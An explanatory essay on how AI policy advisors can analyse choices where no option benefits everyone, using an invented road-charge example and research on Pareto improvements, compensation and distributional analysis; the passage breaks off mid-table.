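# How AI advisors should handle policy choices where no option benefits everyone

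## What the advisor is asked, and what "benefits everyone" means

Public policies nearly always leave some people better off and others worse off. A road charge shortens the drive for people who can easily pay it but takes money from people who can't easily pay. Putting a clinic in one district means another district goes without it. Two fields developed to study such choices. Welfare economics judges policies by how well off they leave people, and social choice theory studies procedures for combining many people's rankings into one.

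People who face these choices now often also ask an AI system about them. An AI advisor is any AI system that someone asks to inform or recommend a decision that a person will then make, whether it is a chatbot on a minister's phone or a specialised tool inside a department. The advisor's task is difficult because a question like "which design should the city adopt?" usually has no answer that is best for everybody. Evidence about what each design would do can rule out some options, but it cannot determine whose loss should count for less.

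### Who asks, and for what

Some heads of government use AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The first is a request for facts, and the second is close to a request for judgement. A year later the United Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). The same month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an "agentic" platform, meaning AI that can carry out tasks in several steps. AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes, according to *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (The National,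 2026).

The United States Congress is more divided in its use of AI. Senator Angus King consulted the chatbot Claude during a hearing to get figures on wind and solar capacity. He said he found it very useful for data but was careful with its analysis (Bobic and Larreal, 2026, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*). More than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Senate rules also allow offices to use chatbots but not more advanced tools (McDaniel, 2026, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*).

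AI use is common among officials further down the hierarchy. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. It found that 68 percent had used generative AI at work, and that in Britain the share had risen from 22 percent in 2023 to 55 percent. Much of this use was on the workers' own initiative. In the EU countries, 65 percent used generative AI, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. Workers used it mostly for emails and reports. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and do not represent any country's public workforce, and fewer than one in ten worked in legislation and governance. The survey is therefore good evidence that officials use these tools, but only weak evidence of how often they ask them for policy advice.

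Some of the output also enters the public record unlabelled. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them. They then applied it to newer British ministerial statements and Swedish motions, and found that undisclosed AI writing rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022.

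The closest look at what policy officials want to know comes from Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation that built Policy Atlas, an AI tool for finding and summarising evidence on policies from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 40 people at Britain's health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office used the tool on live policy questions. Users mostly wanted to orient themselves quickly, find relevant evidence and compare what other jurisdictions had tried. One research officer said the tool had saved a great deal of time on a request of that kind, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Nesta has an interest in promoting its own product, which makes its report of this limitation easier to believe.

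Policy Atlas and Kanders also describe the document officials would like: an organised set of options, with each option's design, outcomes, costs, risks, strength of evidence, implementation needs and chances of working in Britain. An advisor could cover all of these without saying who would bear the costs.

Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested models in a role closer to a legislator's aide. They gave 15 Romanian law proposals to each of six models and asked for the most likely official memorandum explaining why the law was needed, five times per proposal. Another language model then graded the 450 results against the real memoranda on a five-point scale. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, and three from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did well on routine bills, such as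 those that write EU directives into national law, but gave plausible reasons with no foundation for politically unusual ones.

Fifteen bills is a small sample, and newer models have since appeared. A bigger worry is that the benchmark is an official memorandum, which makes the case for a bill. A model that reproduces the memorandum perfectly has shown that it can argue for the proposal, but not that it can tell a legislator who would be worse off.

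The wording of the request probably also matters. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on AI-supported decisions, sorted the roles in them into 17 patterns, and found that the choice of pattern could change a model's output. The test cases were medical diagnoses, so the size of any effect in policy work is unknown. Still, a council should expect a different document if it asks for "the case for design X" than if it asks "who loses under design X?"

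### Better off than what?

Any claim that an option benefits people needs a baseline for comparison. Unless the advisor names another, the baseline is the status quo, meaning what will happen if the decision-maker adopts none of the options. The status quo includes changes that would happen anyway. If traffic will grow next year regardless, for example, the status quo for a road charge includes the extra traffic. A loser is a person whom an option leaves worse off than the baseline.

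A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Let *u*ᵢ(S) be how well off person *i* is under option S. Then S is a Pareto improvement on T if *u*ᵢ(S) ≥ *u*ᵢ(T) for every person *i*, and *u*ᵢ(S) > *u*ᵢ(T) for at least one. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other available option is a Pareto improvement on it.

People with very different politics can agree on this criterion because it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Not everyone will accept it, though. A change that gave $900 to the richest household in a city and nothing to anyone else would qualify, and some people would object to the wider gap. The criterion is also strict, since it rules out any change that makes even one person worse off, however rich that person is and however small the loss.

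### A road charge and five households

In this invented example, a city is considering three designs for a road charge, X, Y and Z, which would affect five households. The figures show each design's yearly effect on each household, in dollars, compared with having no charge.

| Household | Income | No charge | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | 0 | −200 | +200 | +50 |
| B | $30,000 | 0 | −100 | +150 | +40 |
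| C | $40,000 | 0 | +50 | −150 | +80 |
| D | $60,000 | 0 | +300 | −20 | −40 |
| E | $150,000 | 0 | +900 | −100 | −110 |

Each design has a minus sign in its column, so none is a Pareto improvement on the status quo. A and B lose under X; C, D and E lose under Y; and D and E lose under Z. One of the four options, including no charge, could still be Pareto-better than another, and checking that takes six comparisons.

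| Comparison | Better off under the first | Better off under the second |
|---|---|---|
| No charge or X | A, B | C, D, E |
| No charge or Y | C, D, E | A, B |
| No charge or Z | D, E | A, B, C |
| X or Y | C, D, E | A, B |
| X or Z | D, E | A, B, C |
| Y or Z | A, B, D, E | C |

In every row, at least one household gains and at least one loses. All four options, including doing nothing, are therefore Pareto-efficient, and the Pareto criterion alone is not enough to choose among them. Although no charge design benefits everyone, the criterion gives no more reason to keep the status quo than to adopt X. A, for example, is $200 a year worse off with no charge than with Y.

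Of the comparisons, Y against Z comes closest to one option being better for everyone. Four households do better under Y, by $150, $110, $20 and $10, and only C does better under Z, by $230. Whether a household counts as a winner also depends on the baseline. Under Y, D loses $20 compared with no charge but gains $20 compared with Z, so an advocate of Y who used Z as the baseline without saying so could truthfully list D among the winners.

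Calling an option "efficient" is also weaker praise than it sounds. X is efficient, even though it takes money from the two poorest households. Whether an option is efficient also depends on what else is on the list. If engineers found a change to Z that gave C another $10 and cost nobody anything, the old Z would no longer be efficient, though D and E would still lose under the new one. Payments from winners to losers could add more options, although the economist James Sallee has argued that governments can seldom target such payments well enough to leave no losers.

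### Preferences, facts and values

The figures in the example show how much money each household would gain or lose, but not which design it wants. Textbook welfare economics often counts a person as better off with whatever they would choose, which sensibly defers to people's judgement about their own lives. But people can be mistaken about how a policy will affect them, and they can care about how it affects others. C might favour Y after hearing that it helps families on modest incomes, unaware that it would cost C $150.

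Concern for others can change whether one option is Pareto-better than another. Suppose C, D and E dislike what X does to A and B so much that they would rather have no charge. Then all five households prefer no charge to X, so the status quo is Pareto-better when judged by preferences but not when judged by dollars. Neither reading is wrong, so an advisor that writes that an option "benefits" someone has to say which one it means.

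A second distinction is between factual and value disagreements. A factual disagreement is about what an option would cause, and evidence could settle it. A value disagreement is about which outcomes matter more. One can tell them apart by asking whether the disagreement would remain if both sides accepted every number in the table. Whether Y would really cost D $20 is a factual question that better traffic counts might settle. But two councillors could accept all the numbers and still disagree about whether E's $900 justifies A's loss of $200.

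Real requests tend to mix questions of fact and value. A former special adviser to the British prime minister told Policy Atlas and Kanders that it would be useful to see quickly that a specific intervention "does work". Whether a road charge cuts traffic by a tenth is a question of fact, but whether that counts as working if A and B pay for it is partly a question of value. An advisor that answers "yes, it works" therefore makes a value judgment while appearing only to report a fact.

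### Hidden losers and false consensus

An especially easy error in advice on choices like this is to hide the losers, which an advisor can do without saying anything false. A briefing could correctly report that X leaves households $190 a year better off on average and that three households in five gain, but a councillor who read only that would not learn that the two poorest households lose. Omissions can also come from the model's training. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, point out that what is absent from a model's training data is largely absent from its output. They ask policymakers to work out whom the model has probably under-represented each time they use it to collect, interpret, synthesise or draft, and to look elsewhere for the missing information.

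Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls British policies that "four blokes from the same school" put together overnight in Downing Street to be announced in the morning. She blames most failures on nobody asking about the flaws, and especially on nobody asking the people who would have to deliver the policy. Her main example is a 2014 reform of probation in England and Wales. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, which on its own looks like success, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent, which more than offset the gain. An AI advisor helping to draft such a policy might be the only participant to ask who would lose from it, or it might just as easily polish the policy for the announcement.

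The other error is false consensus, which means reporting more agreement than there is among the people concerned. Suppose the city consults the five households, and all of them write that traffic is too heavy and that any charge should be fair. A summary might conclude that residents broadly support a fair road charge, but each household can use "fair" to mean a different design. If each wants the design that pays it most, A and B want Y, C wants Z, and D and E want X.

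Ordinary document processing can produce the same result with no intent to mislead. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents work in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle had a model extract themes from 63 United Nations documents, one at a time. The model returned 57 overlapping themes, which further passes merged and trimmed to nine under criteria the researchers had set. As Leam writes, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist." Officials use the same kind of software on consultation responses, where a rule that merges "fair to drivers" and "fair to the poor" into one theme makes a dispute look like a shared view. AI-written group statements, which are meant to express what a group jointly accepts, carry a similar risk.

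False consensus is the harder of the two to detect from documents alone. An official can use the table of effects to find the losers whom a briefing on X left out, but the only way to find out whether A and E agreed to anything is to go back and ask them.

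## Checking whether any option can benefit everyone

In the road charge example, each of the four options leaves someone worse off than another option would, but there may be others that nobody has listed. An advisor should check whether a new design, a combination of designs or a set of payments would leave nobody worse off than the status quo before telling the city that it must choose whose loss to accept. If such an option exists, the council may be able to avoid most of the argument.

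### The case for looking

Some writers expect AI advisors to be very good at this kind of search. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes negotiation tools that could simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of deals before proposing one. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines every government taking advice from trusted AI systems during a race to build more powerful AI. Each government would know that its rivals were getting equally good advice, and he expects this to turn a contest into cooperation "where everyone benefits".

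Both discuss problems where some option would benefit everyone, but the parties struggle to find it or trust it. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that leaders often go to war because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. War usually leaves both sides worse off than some settlement would, and an advisor might help them find and trust that settlement. With the road charge, however, A would still do best under Y and E under X even if all five households knew every figure in the table and trusted each other completely.

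Goldhaber also worries that advisors might entrench what each user already believes, and that people might be unable to check whether the advice is wise. 80,000 Hours points out that groups with better negotiation tools could use them to gain an advantage over groups without them. In the example, E is more likely than A to have such a tool.

Eric Drexler, who writes about emerging technologies, argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that if humanity had a thousand times its present resources, cooperation would be a safer way to become better off than fighting. A later essay with the same title models two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by 50 percent, both can gain, but each needs at least a third of the new total to avoid losing. If it grows a thousandfold, a party gains with any share above 0.05 percent. Taking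 90 percent instead of half then matters less, and trying to take it risks a conflict that could destroy the gains.

The essay describes futures in which "(almost) everyone is better off", but a Pareto improvement allows no exceptions. The argument also works only if the parties face a single decision about an enormous expansion. Design X creates $950 a year for five households with a combined income of $300,000, an increase of about 0.3 percent. Most policy choices are much closer to that than to a thousandfold increase.

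### How a longer list can help

Payments are the most obvious way to turn a gain for most people into a gain for all. Under X, the winners gain $1,250 and the losers lose $300. If E paid A $210 and B $110, A and B would each end up $10 ahead and E would keep $580. As Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts, the economist Nicholas Kaldor made the same point about tariffs in 1939: a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost. (Whether a change is good when the winners could pay but don't is a separate question.)

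The city could also bundle measures that hurt different people. Suppose a better bus service, paid for by a property levy, would help A and B but hurt the other three. Neither X nor the bus plan would benefit everyone by itself, but the two together would. Trades of this kind between legislators are called logrolling.

The city could also mix the designs it already has. If it ran X for a fifth of the year, Y for a fifth and Z for three fifths, and each design's effects shrank in proportion to the time it ran, all five households would gain.

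| Household | X alone | Bus plan alone | X and bus plan | Mix of X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −200 | +250 | +50 | +30 |
| B | −100 | +150 | +50 | +34 |
| C | +50 | −20 | +30 | +28 |
| D | +300 | −50 | +250 | +32 |
| E | +900 | −200 | +700 | +94 |

The mix works even though each of its three designs makes at least two households worse off, because the designs don't all hurt the same households. Someone who compared the designs two at a time would miss it, but a computer could find it almost instantly by trying different shares of each.

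The gains are small, though. C would be only $28 a year better off, and a charge that kept changing would cost money to run. Households also choose cars, jobs and homes for longer than a season, so the effects might not shrink in proportion.

### Why gains for everyone are rare

These solutions also depend on there being only five households, each with one known figure. The chance that nobody loses shrinks quickly as the group grows. Suppose a policy gives each of 100 people a 90 percent chance of not losing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody loses is then 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. For a 50 percent chance that nobody loses, each person would need about a 99.3 percent chance of not losing.

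People's interests are seldom independent, and this can greatly change the chance that nobody loses. If all 100 people gained or lost together, as they might from a cleaner water supply, that chance would be 90 percent. If they belonged to ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group had the same result, it would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

A policy is even less likely to benefit everyone when some people gain at others' expense. For example, a scheme might take $99 from one person in 100, chosen at random, and give $1 to each of the others. Everyone has a 99 percent chance of gaining, but somebody always loses. An advisor therefore needs to know each person's odds, which people gain and lose together, and how much of the policy's effect is money moving from one person to another. With a road charge, faster traffic helps many drivers at once, but the charge takes money from particular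 people.

### Why payments miss the losers

Payments could repair the remaining losses if the government knew how much each person had lost. It usually knows much less than that.

Each row of the road charge table now stands for an income band instead of a single household. X has the same average effect on each band as it had on the single household, but half the households in the band do $400 better than the average and half do $400 worse, perhaps because some live near a station and others drive to night shifts. The city knows only each household's income, so it has to pay or charge every household in a band the same amount.

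| Band | Average effect of X | Effect on the worse-off half | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −200 | −600 | must pay 600 |
| B | −100 | −500 | must pay 500 |
| C | +50 | −350 | must pay 350 |
| D | +300 | −100 | must pay 100 |
| E | +900 | +500 | can charge 500 |

For every five households, one from each band, the city would need $1,550 in payments to spare everyone a loss, and it can raise only $500 without creating new losers in band E. X still creates $950 for those five households, an average of $190 each, but much of the gain goes to households that the city can't tell apart from the losers. If the spread were *v* dollars instead of $400, the worst cases in the five bands would add up to 950 − 5*v*. Payments could then spare everyone only if *v* were no more than $190, the average gain.

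Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, proved a more general result of this kind. (Arthur Pigou was the economist who proposed taxing activities that harm other people, such as pollution.) Let *c*ᵢ be the burden that a policy places on person *i* and *t*ᵢ the payment that person receives. Let *g* be the average benefit, such as less damage from climate change, to the people who bear the burden. Finally, let *d* be the average amount by which burdens exceed the revenue available for payments. Then a Pareto improvement is impossible if

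average of |*c*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ| > 2*g* − *d*.

The left side is the average miss, meaning how far a person's payment is from their burden in either direction. The proof is easiest to follow when revenue equals burdens, so that *d* is zero. Total overpayments then equal total underpayments, so underpayments make up half of the total miss. If the average miss is *m*, underpayments average *m*/2 per person. The policy's benefits average *g* per person. If *m*/2 is greater than *g*, the benefits are too small to cover the underpayments, even if they all go to underpaid people.

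The condition is a lenient test because it allows for that luck. Suppose the city uses payments to bring every band to the same average gain of $190. Each household is still $400 above or below that average, so the average miss is $400. That is only $20 more than twice the average gain, so the condition barely rules out sparing everyone. The direct calculation shows a shortfall of $1,050 for every five households. A policy that passes Sallee's test may therefore still fail to benefit everyone.

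### What Sallee found

Sallee applied the condition to a tax of 10 cents a gallon on motor fuel, using 197,668 household records from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1996 to 2016. He valued the damage from carbon at $40 a ton and assumed that a 10 percent rise in price would eventually cut fuel use by 4 percent. He also credited American households with the whole world's climate benefit, which made it easier to find a way to benefit everyone.

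On these assumptions, the tax cost the average household $91 a year and raised $90, and the climate benefit was worth $8.30. The average miss therefore had to be below about $16.

Sallee then measured how well a government could predict each household's burden from facts it might reasonably use to set payments: family size, ages, marriage, state, urban or rural location, and income. These explained about 36 percent of the variation in burdens. A formula designed to minimize the average error still had an average error of $43. Adding vehicle ownership and home energy use reduced it to $39. With a machine-learning method that could choose from 3,352 variables, most of them combinations of the original ones, the average error was still $43.

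Under the targeted payments, 37 percent of households lost. A similar share lost when every household received the same payment, but their average loss was larger.

The share of losers depends heavily on how large the benefits are. When Sallee raised the benefit from about $0.31 to $2 a gallon, to count reductions in harms such as traffic accidents, the share fell to 15.5 percent. It fell to 6.2 percent when he also assumed that drivers would respond twice as strongly to the price. At $2 a gallon, the average benefit is more than $50, so the tax easily meets the condition, but about one household in six still loses.

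Errors in the survey probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because households misremember what they spent and no payment formula can predict their mistakes. Sallee replies that poor data would also make it harder for a government to compensate people. That is a good reply on whether a government could find the losers, but some doubt remains about how many there are.

With enough data, a modern AI system could probably predict the burdens better, but basing payments on those predictions can weaken the tax. A government could predict fuel bills almost perfectly from records of fuel purchases, but if a household got back whatever it paid in tax, the tax would give it no reason to drive less. Payments based on commuting distance or the type of car would also weaken the tax, though less. Letting people opt out of both the tax and the payment doesn't help either. The losers would leave, the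 revenue for everyone else's payments would shrink, and more households would become losers and leave too.

Other goods looked no more promising. The same kinds of household characteristics explained 33 percent of the variation in spending on electricity, 13 percent for alcohol and 5 percent for tobacco. They explained 49 percent of the variation in total energy spending, more than for any single fuel, which gives some support to bundling taxes.

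### Later evidence

Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, also find that changes to the income tax can't compensate every household exactly when households with the same income use different amounts of carbon-intensive energy. But this barely changes the carbon tax they recommend. In their model of the United States, which includes a concern for inequality, the best single rate was only 0.2 cents below the standard level of about 40 cents per dollar spent on energy. Allowing for differences between households with the same income made that gap even smaller.

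A policy can be worth adopting even if it creates losers who can't be fully compensated. Sallee agrees, noting that someone trying to maximise total welfare has no reason to favour the status quo. He cares about losers mainly because they can block a policy.

New York City's congestion charge is an example of the difficulty. Since January 2025, most passenger cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times have paid $9. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, estimate that the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11 percent. They also found that it sped up many uncharged trips outside the zone, and that these small gains account for most of the total benefit to drivers. The city has no easy way to collect part of those drivers' gain and pass it to the people who lose. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of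 Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), found that speeds on roads within the Bronx fell by 2.5 percent, although the team has since revised its main speed estimates.

Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, modelled what it would take to compensate those made worse off. They estimated the loss from costlier or less convenient travel at about $240 million a year, well below the $450 million the transit authority expects to keep after costs. A fare subsidy of $136 million a year would offset the total loss for city residents. Making every population group and county better off would take both a subsidy of $100 million to $300 million a year and waits for public transport that are one to two minutes shorter.

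This may be less affordable than it looks, because the authority has already assigned the toll revenue to transit repairs and improvements. Ren and colleagues also count a group as spared if it gains as a whole, but a nurse who drives in from a county that gains on average could still lose.

### What compensation has achieved in practice

Canada's federal government compensated households for a carbon price on a large scale by returning most of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge to them. The payments depended on province, family size and whether the household was rural, which are the same kinds of facts that Sallee used. Families of the same size in the same place therefore received the same amount however much they drove. Despite the payments, the government ended the consumer charge in April 2025.

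The United States has a much longer record of compensating workers who lose their jobs to imports. Leibenluft traces the history of its programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 when President Kennedy was seeking to lower tariffs. The programme promised eligible workers up to 75 percent of their previous wage for a year. In the first six years, workers and firms filed 26 applications and officials approved none. The law required proof that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of the job loss, and the commission in charge interpreted that rule very strictly.

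Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Another expansion in 2009 helped bring certifications to about 280,000 in fiscal year 2010.

The programme is now closing. The Department of Labor stopped investigating new petitions in July 2022, and annual funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $32 million in 2025, according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. A bill to revive the programme went to a House committee in March 2026 (LegiScan, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, 2026).

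The aid did help many of the people who received it. Approval depended partly on luck, because some investigators were more lenient than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* used this variation to estimate the aid's effect in data on 300,000 workers. It found that approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years than displaced workers who were turned down, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This comparison can't show whether the aid made anyone as well off as before the job loss.

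The aid was minor for the economy as a whole. IZA World of Labor's *Trade and labor markets* judges such programmes "too small to be economically consequential". *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports were still suffering in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge levelled off.

Given this history, people can reasonably doubt a promise of compensation. The loss usually comes first, and the payment depends on what later governments decide. Someone who loses a job to imports today can't file a new petition for trade aid, despite what Congress promised in 1962. Suppose the city promises A $210 a year to make up for the $200 that X costs A. A comes out ahead on average only if the chance of being paid is above 95 percent.

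Benefits can also be hard to see. Drivers notice a tax at the pump, but they may never notice the climate damage it prevents. Sallee points out that this makes it hard to convince people who benefit that they do.

Leibenluft recommends that governments match aid to the size of the disruption, deliver it quickly and stop using it as a bargaining chip. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI systems could check whether parties are keeping their agreements. That could help when cheating is hard to detect, but Congress openly let trade aid expire, so better monitoring would not have stopped it.

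An advisor should therefore treat a payment as part of an option only if the decision-maker can adopt the two together, with money set aside and a rule for who qualifies. If the city can adopt only X now and hopes to arrange payments later, the advice should list A and B as losers under X.

### Gains in expectation

An option can also be good for everyone in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes, and still be certain to leave someone worse off. Suppose the city can't change its charge during the year, so it draws lots instead, with a one in five chance of X, one in five of Y and three in five of Z. Each household's expected gain is in the last column of the earlier table, and all five gains are at least $28. But whichever option is drawn, at least two households will lose.

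An advisor that wrote "all five households benefit" would be describing only their prospects before the draw. C might reasonably refuse the gamble, because C would face a one in five chance of losing $150 for an expected gain of only $28. The household that lost would also have a reason to demand another draw.

A more practical version of the idea is that losses even out over many policies. Suppose each policy has an even chance of giving a household $590 or costing it $210, which is an average gain of $190 with the same $400 spread as before. Half of all households have lost after one policy, but only about 2 percent have lost overall after 20 independent policies. In a city of 100,000 households, that still leaves about 2,000 losers, far fewer than the 50,000 after one policy.

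This only works if different people lose each time. Households in Band A lose an average of $200 under X, so 20 policies with the same pattern would cost them an average of $4,000 each. An advisor that relies on losses evening out should therefore check who lost under the city's last few policies. It should also consider what people already know. Households in A know they are poor, so telling them that a randomly chosen household gains $190 under X won't reassure them.

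### When to stop looking

An advisor could keep inventing packages indefinitely, but meanwhile the status quo would continue and households would miss the gains that a charge could bring them.

One practical test is to add up the worst case in each group that the city can tell apart, counting losses as negative, and subtract the cost of running the scheme. If the groups differ in size, the advisor first multiplies each group's worst case by its number of households. If the total is below zero, no payments based on that information can spare everyone. For X, the total is −$1,050 for every five households. The city would need to find another $1,050 in gains for every five households, or learn enough about its residents to reduce the unexplained spread from $400 to $190. The mix of X, Y and Z creates only $218 for every five households, so payments could spare everyone only if the spread were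 no more than about $44. When the worst cases are unknown, the advisor can use Sallee's condition, a rougher check based on average misses.

If the total is negative, payments can't make everyone better off, but a different design might. Sallee suggests looking for policies where those who pay are also those who benefit, or for packages of taxes that have different losers. Governments could also base payments on past use, which people can no longer change. They already do this when they give pollution permits to firms, but it is harder with households, which form, split up and move.

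The advisor can stop searching when the total is still negative for every such change that the decision-maker can make. It should also stop when the harm from further delay would outweigh what more searching could plausibly gain. Either way, it can report how far short the best attempt fell, which is more useful than saying that it found nothing.

*Pareto improvements from Lexus Lanes* (Hall, 2018) showed that a toll on some lanes of a congested highway can make every driver better off, even before anyone spends the revenue. Heavy congestion can reduce the number of cars that a road carries. If the toll keeps its lanes moving, they can carry more cars, which leaves fewer for the free lanes. Hall proved that this can work if the drivers who value their time most travel at the peak of rush hour. An advisor who assumes after reading Sallee that any road toll must create losers may therefore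 stop looking too soon for an option that benefits everyone.

Hall's *Can Tolling Help Everyone?* (2021) estimates how large the gains might be. The Cato Institute's summary, published under the same title, covers a 2019 draft based on California's Route 91. In those estimates, tolls on all the lanes produced an average gain of $2,400 a year per driver but cost some drivers $2,390. Tolls on half the lanes produced an average gain of $1,740 and made nobody worse off.

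These figures come from a model of one road, and Sallee notes that Hall's result depends on congestion reducing the number of cars that get through. On other roads, toll lanes may make the free lanes slower, so a city would have to measure its own traffic before relying on the result. Still, an advisor that ranked the two designs by average gain would choose tolls on every lane, because their average gain is $660 a year per driver higher, and might not mention that the other design hurts nobody. The council might prefer the larger gain anyway, but it should know it has the choice.

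## Finding who loses and how much

When nobody can find an option that spares everyone, the council has to decide whose loss to accept, so it needs to know who would lose and by how much. An advisor can work this out in four steps. It chooses and states a baseline, lists everyone the option could affect, estimates how the effects differ within and between groups, and adds the losses that have no price or that fall on people who can't speak for themselves. Economists call this distributional analysis.

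### Choosing the baseline

The baseline matters most when something is about to change anyway. Suppose the city already has a toll that leaves every household $150 a year worse off than no charge would, and the toll will expire in December unless the council renews it. A briefing on X and Z could compare them with the current toll or with what follows if it expires, which is the "no charge" case from the original example.

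| Household | X against no charge | X against old toll | Z against no charge | Z against old toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −200 | −50 | +50 | +200 |
| B | −100 | +50 | +40 | +190 |
| C | +50 | +200 | +80 | +230 |
| D | +300 | +450 | −40 | +110 |
| E | +900 | +1,050 | −110 | +40 |

B loses under X by the first comparison and gains by the second. Switching comparisons changes the result more for Z. All five households gain under Z compared with the old toll, so an advisor that used the toll as its baseline could report that it had found an option that benefits everyone. But if the toll is going to expire, D and E would do better if the council let that happen instead of choosing Z.

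The US Congress had this argument over much larger sums in 2025, when many of its 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. On 1 July, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, analyzed a Senate bill against two baselines. The bill raised taxes on the lowest-income fifth of taxpayers by $4.4 billion in 2027 compared with a "current policy" baseline, in which the old cuts continued, but reduced them by $4.1 billion compared with existing law, under which the cuts would lapse.

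The two analyses agree about what the bill would do. As a group, the lowest fifth receives more from the tax system than it pays in, because some tax credits pay out even to people who owe nothing. Its net receipts in 2027 would be $11.7 billion if the old cuts continued, $7.3 billion under the bill and $3.1 billion if the cuts lapsed. With all three figures, readers can compare the bill with either alternative. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance for officials who assess policy options, similarly recommends that they usually give the costs and benefits of each option in full, including those of "business as usual", instead of setting business as usual to zero and showing only differences from it.

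Under the Green Book, business as usual includes what people, firms and public bodies would do without the new policy. If officials exaggerate the costs of business as usual, any action looks more attractive than it is.

The law doesn't always predict what would happen. If the council has renewed the old toll every year for a decade, it will probably do so again. B gains from X on average only if the chance of renewal is above two thirds. An advisor can give the council that threshold and let the councillors estimate the chance, since they can predict their own votes better than any model.

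Some losses disappear from the analysis if the baseline already includes them. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank, compared the final 2025 law with the taxes people were already paying. ITEP's *Poorest 40% of Americans Would See 2026 Tax Hike from Megabill* (2025) attributes the tax increase largely to lawmakers' decision not to extend enhanced health insurance tax credits. Those credits were going to expire anyway, so a comparison with existing law would not count their loss as an effect of the new law. The households that lost them were still worse off than the year before, and Congress could have prevented that loss.

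Who loses, and how much, also depends on what the analysis counts. The Joint Committee's figures cover only taxes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Distributional Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) looked at household resources, which include benefits, against a baseline of the office's January 2025 projections. Thomson Reuters' *CBO Analyzes Distributional Effects of Budget Act* reports that resources would rise overall through 2034, with gains in the middle and at the top of the income distribution, but that some households would lose.

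### Listing the people affected

It is easy to list those who pay and those who receive something but forget people who bear a side effect. The road charge table covers five households in the city, but a charge could also affect commuters from outside, delivery firms, bus passengers and people on streets that drivers use to avoid it.

Under the Green Book, officials should look beyond their own organisation to other public bodies, businesses, households and charities, and ask whether an improvement in one place would come at the expense of another nearby. They also have to consider groups that equality law protects, such as disabled people. But the guidance defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so an analysis could follow it correctly and still omit a policy's harm to people abroad. A city that counts only its own residents would likewise overlook the commuters.

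Data can exclude people too. The Joint Committee's tables omit taxpayers with negative income and people whom other taxpayers claim as dependents. *Policy impact assessment*, an analysis of Britain's autumn 2025 Budget, uses a model that includes households living entirely on state benefits and pensions. A model that used only payroll records would miss those households, even though a change in benefits might affect them more than anyone else. The analysis also states its baseline, which is the laws in force before the Budget, applied to each year from 2026 to 2030.

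### Looking inside the averages

Suppose a briefing on design Y splits households into those with incomes below $50,000 and those above. The poorer group gains $67 a year on average and the richer group loses $60. C, who is in the poorer group with an income of $40,000, loses $150, more than anyone else under Y. A councillor who sees only the averages might conclude that Y helps people on modest incomes and miss C's loss.

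Narrower income bands would reveal C, but they can't solve the problem entirely. In the earlier version of the example, half the households in each income band did $400 better than the band's average and half did $400 worse. The table shows X for ten such households, two from each band.

| Band | Average effect | Better-off half | Worse-off half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −200 | +200 | −600 |
| B | −100 | +300 | −500 |
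| C | +50 | +450 | −350 |
| D | +300 | +700 | −100 |
| E | +900 | +1,300 | +500 |

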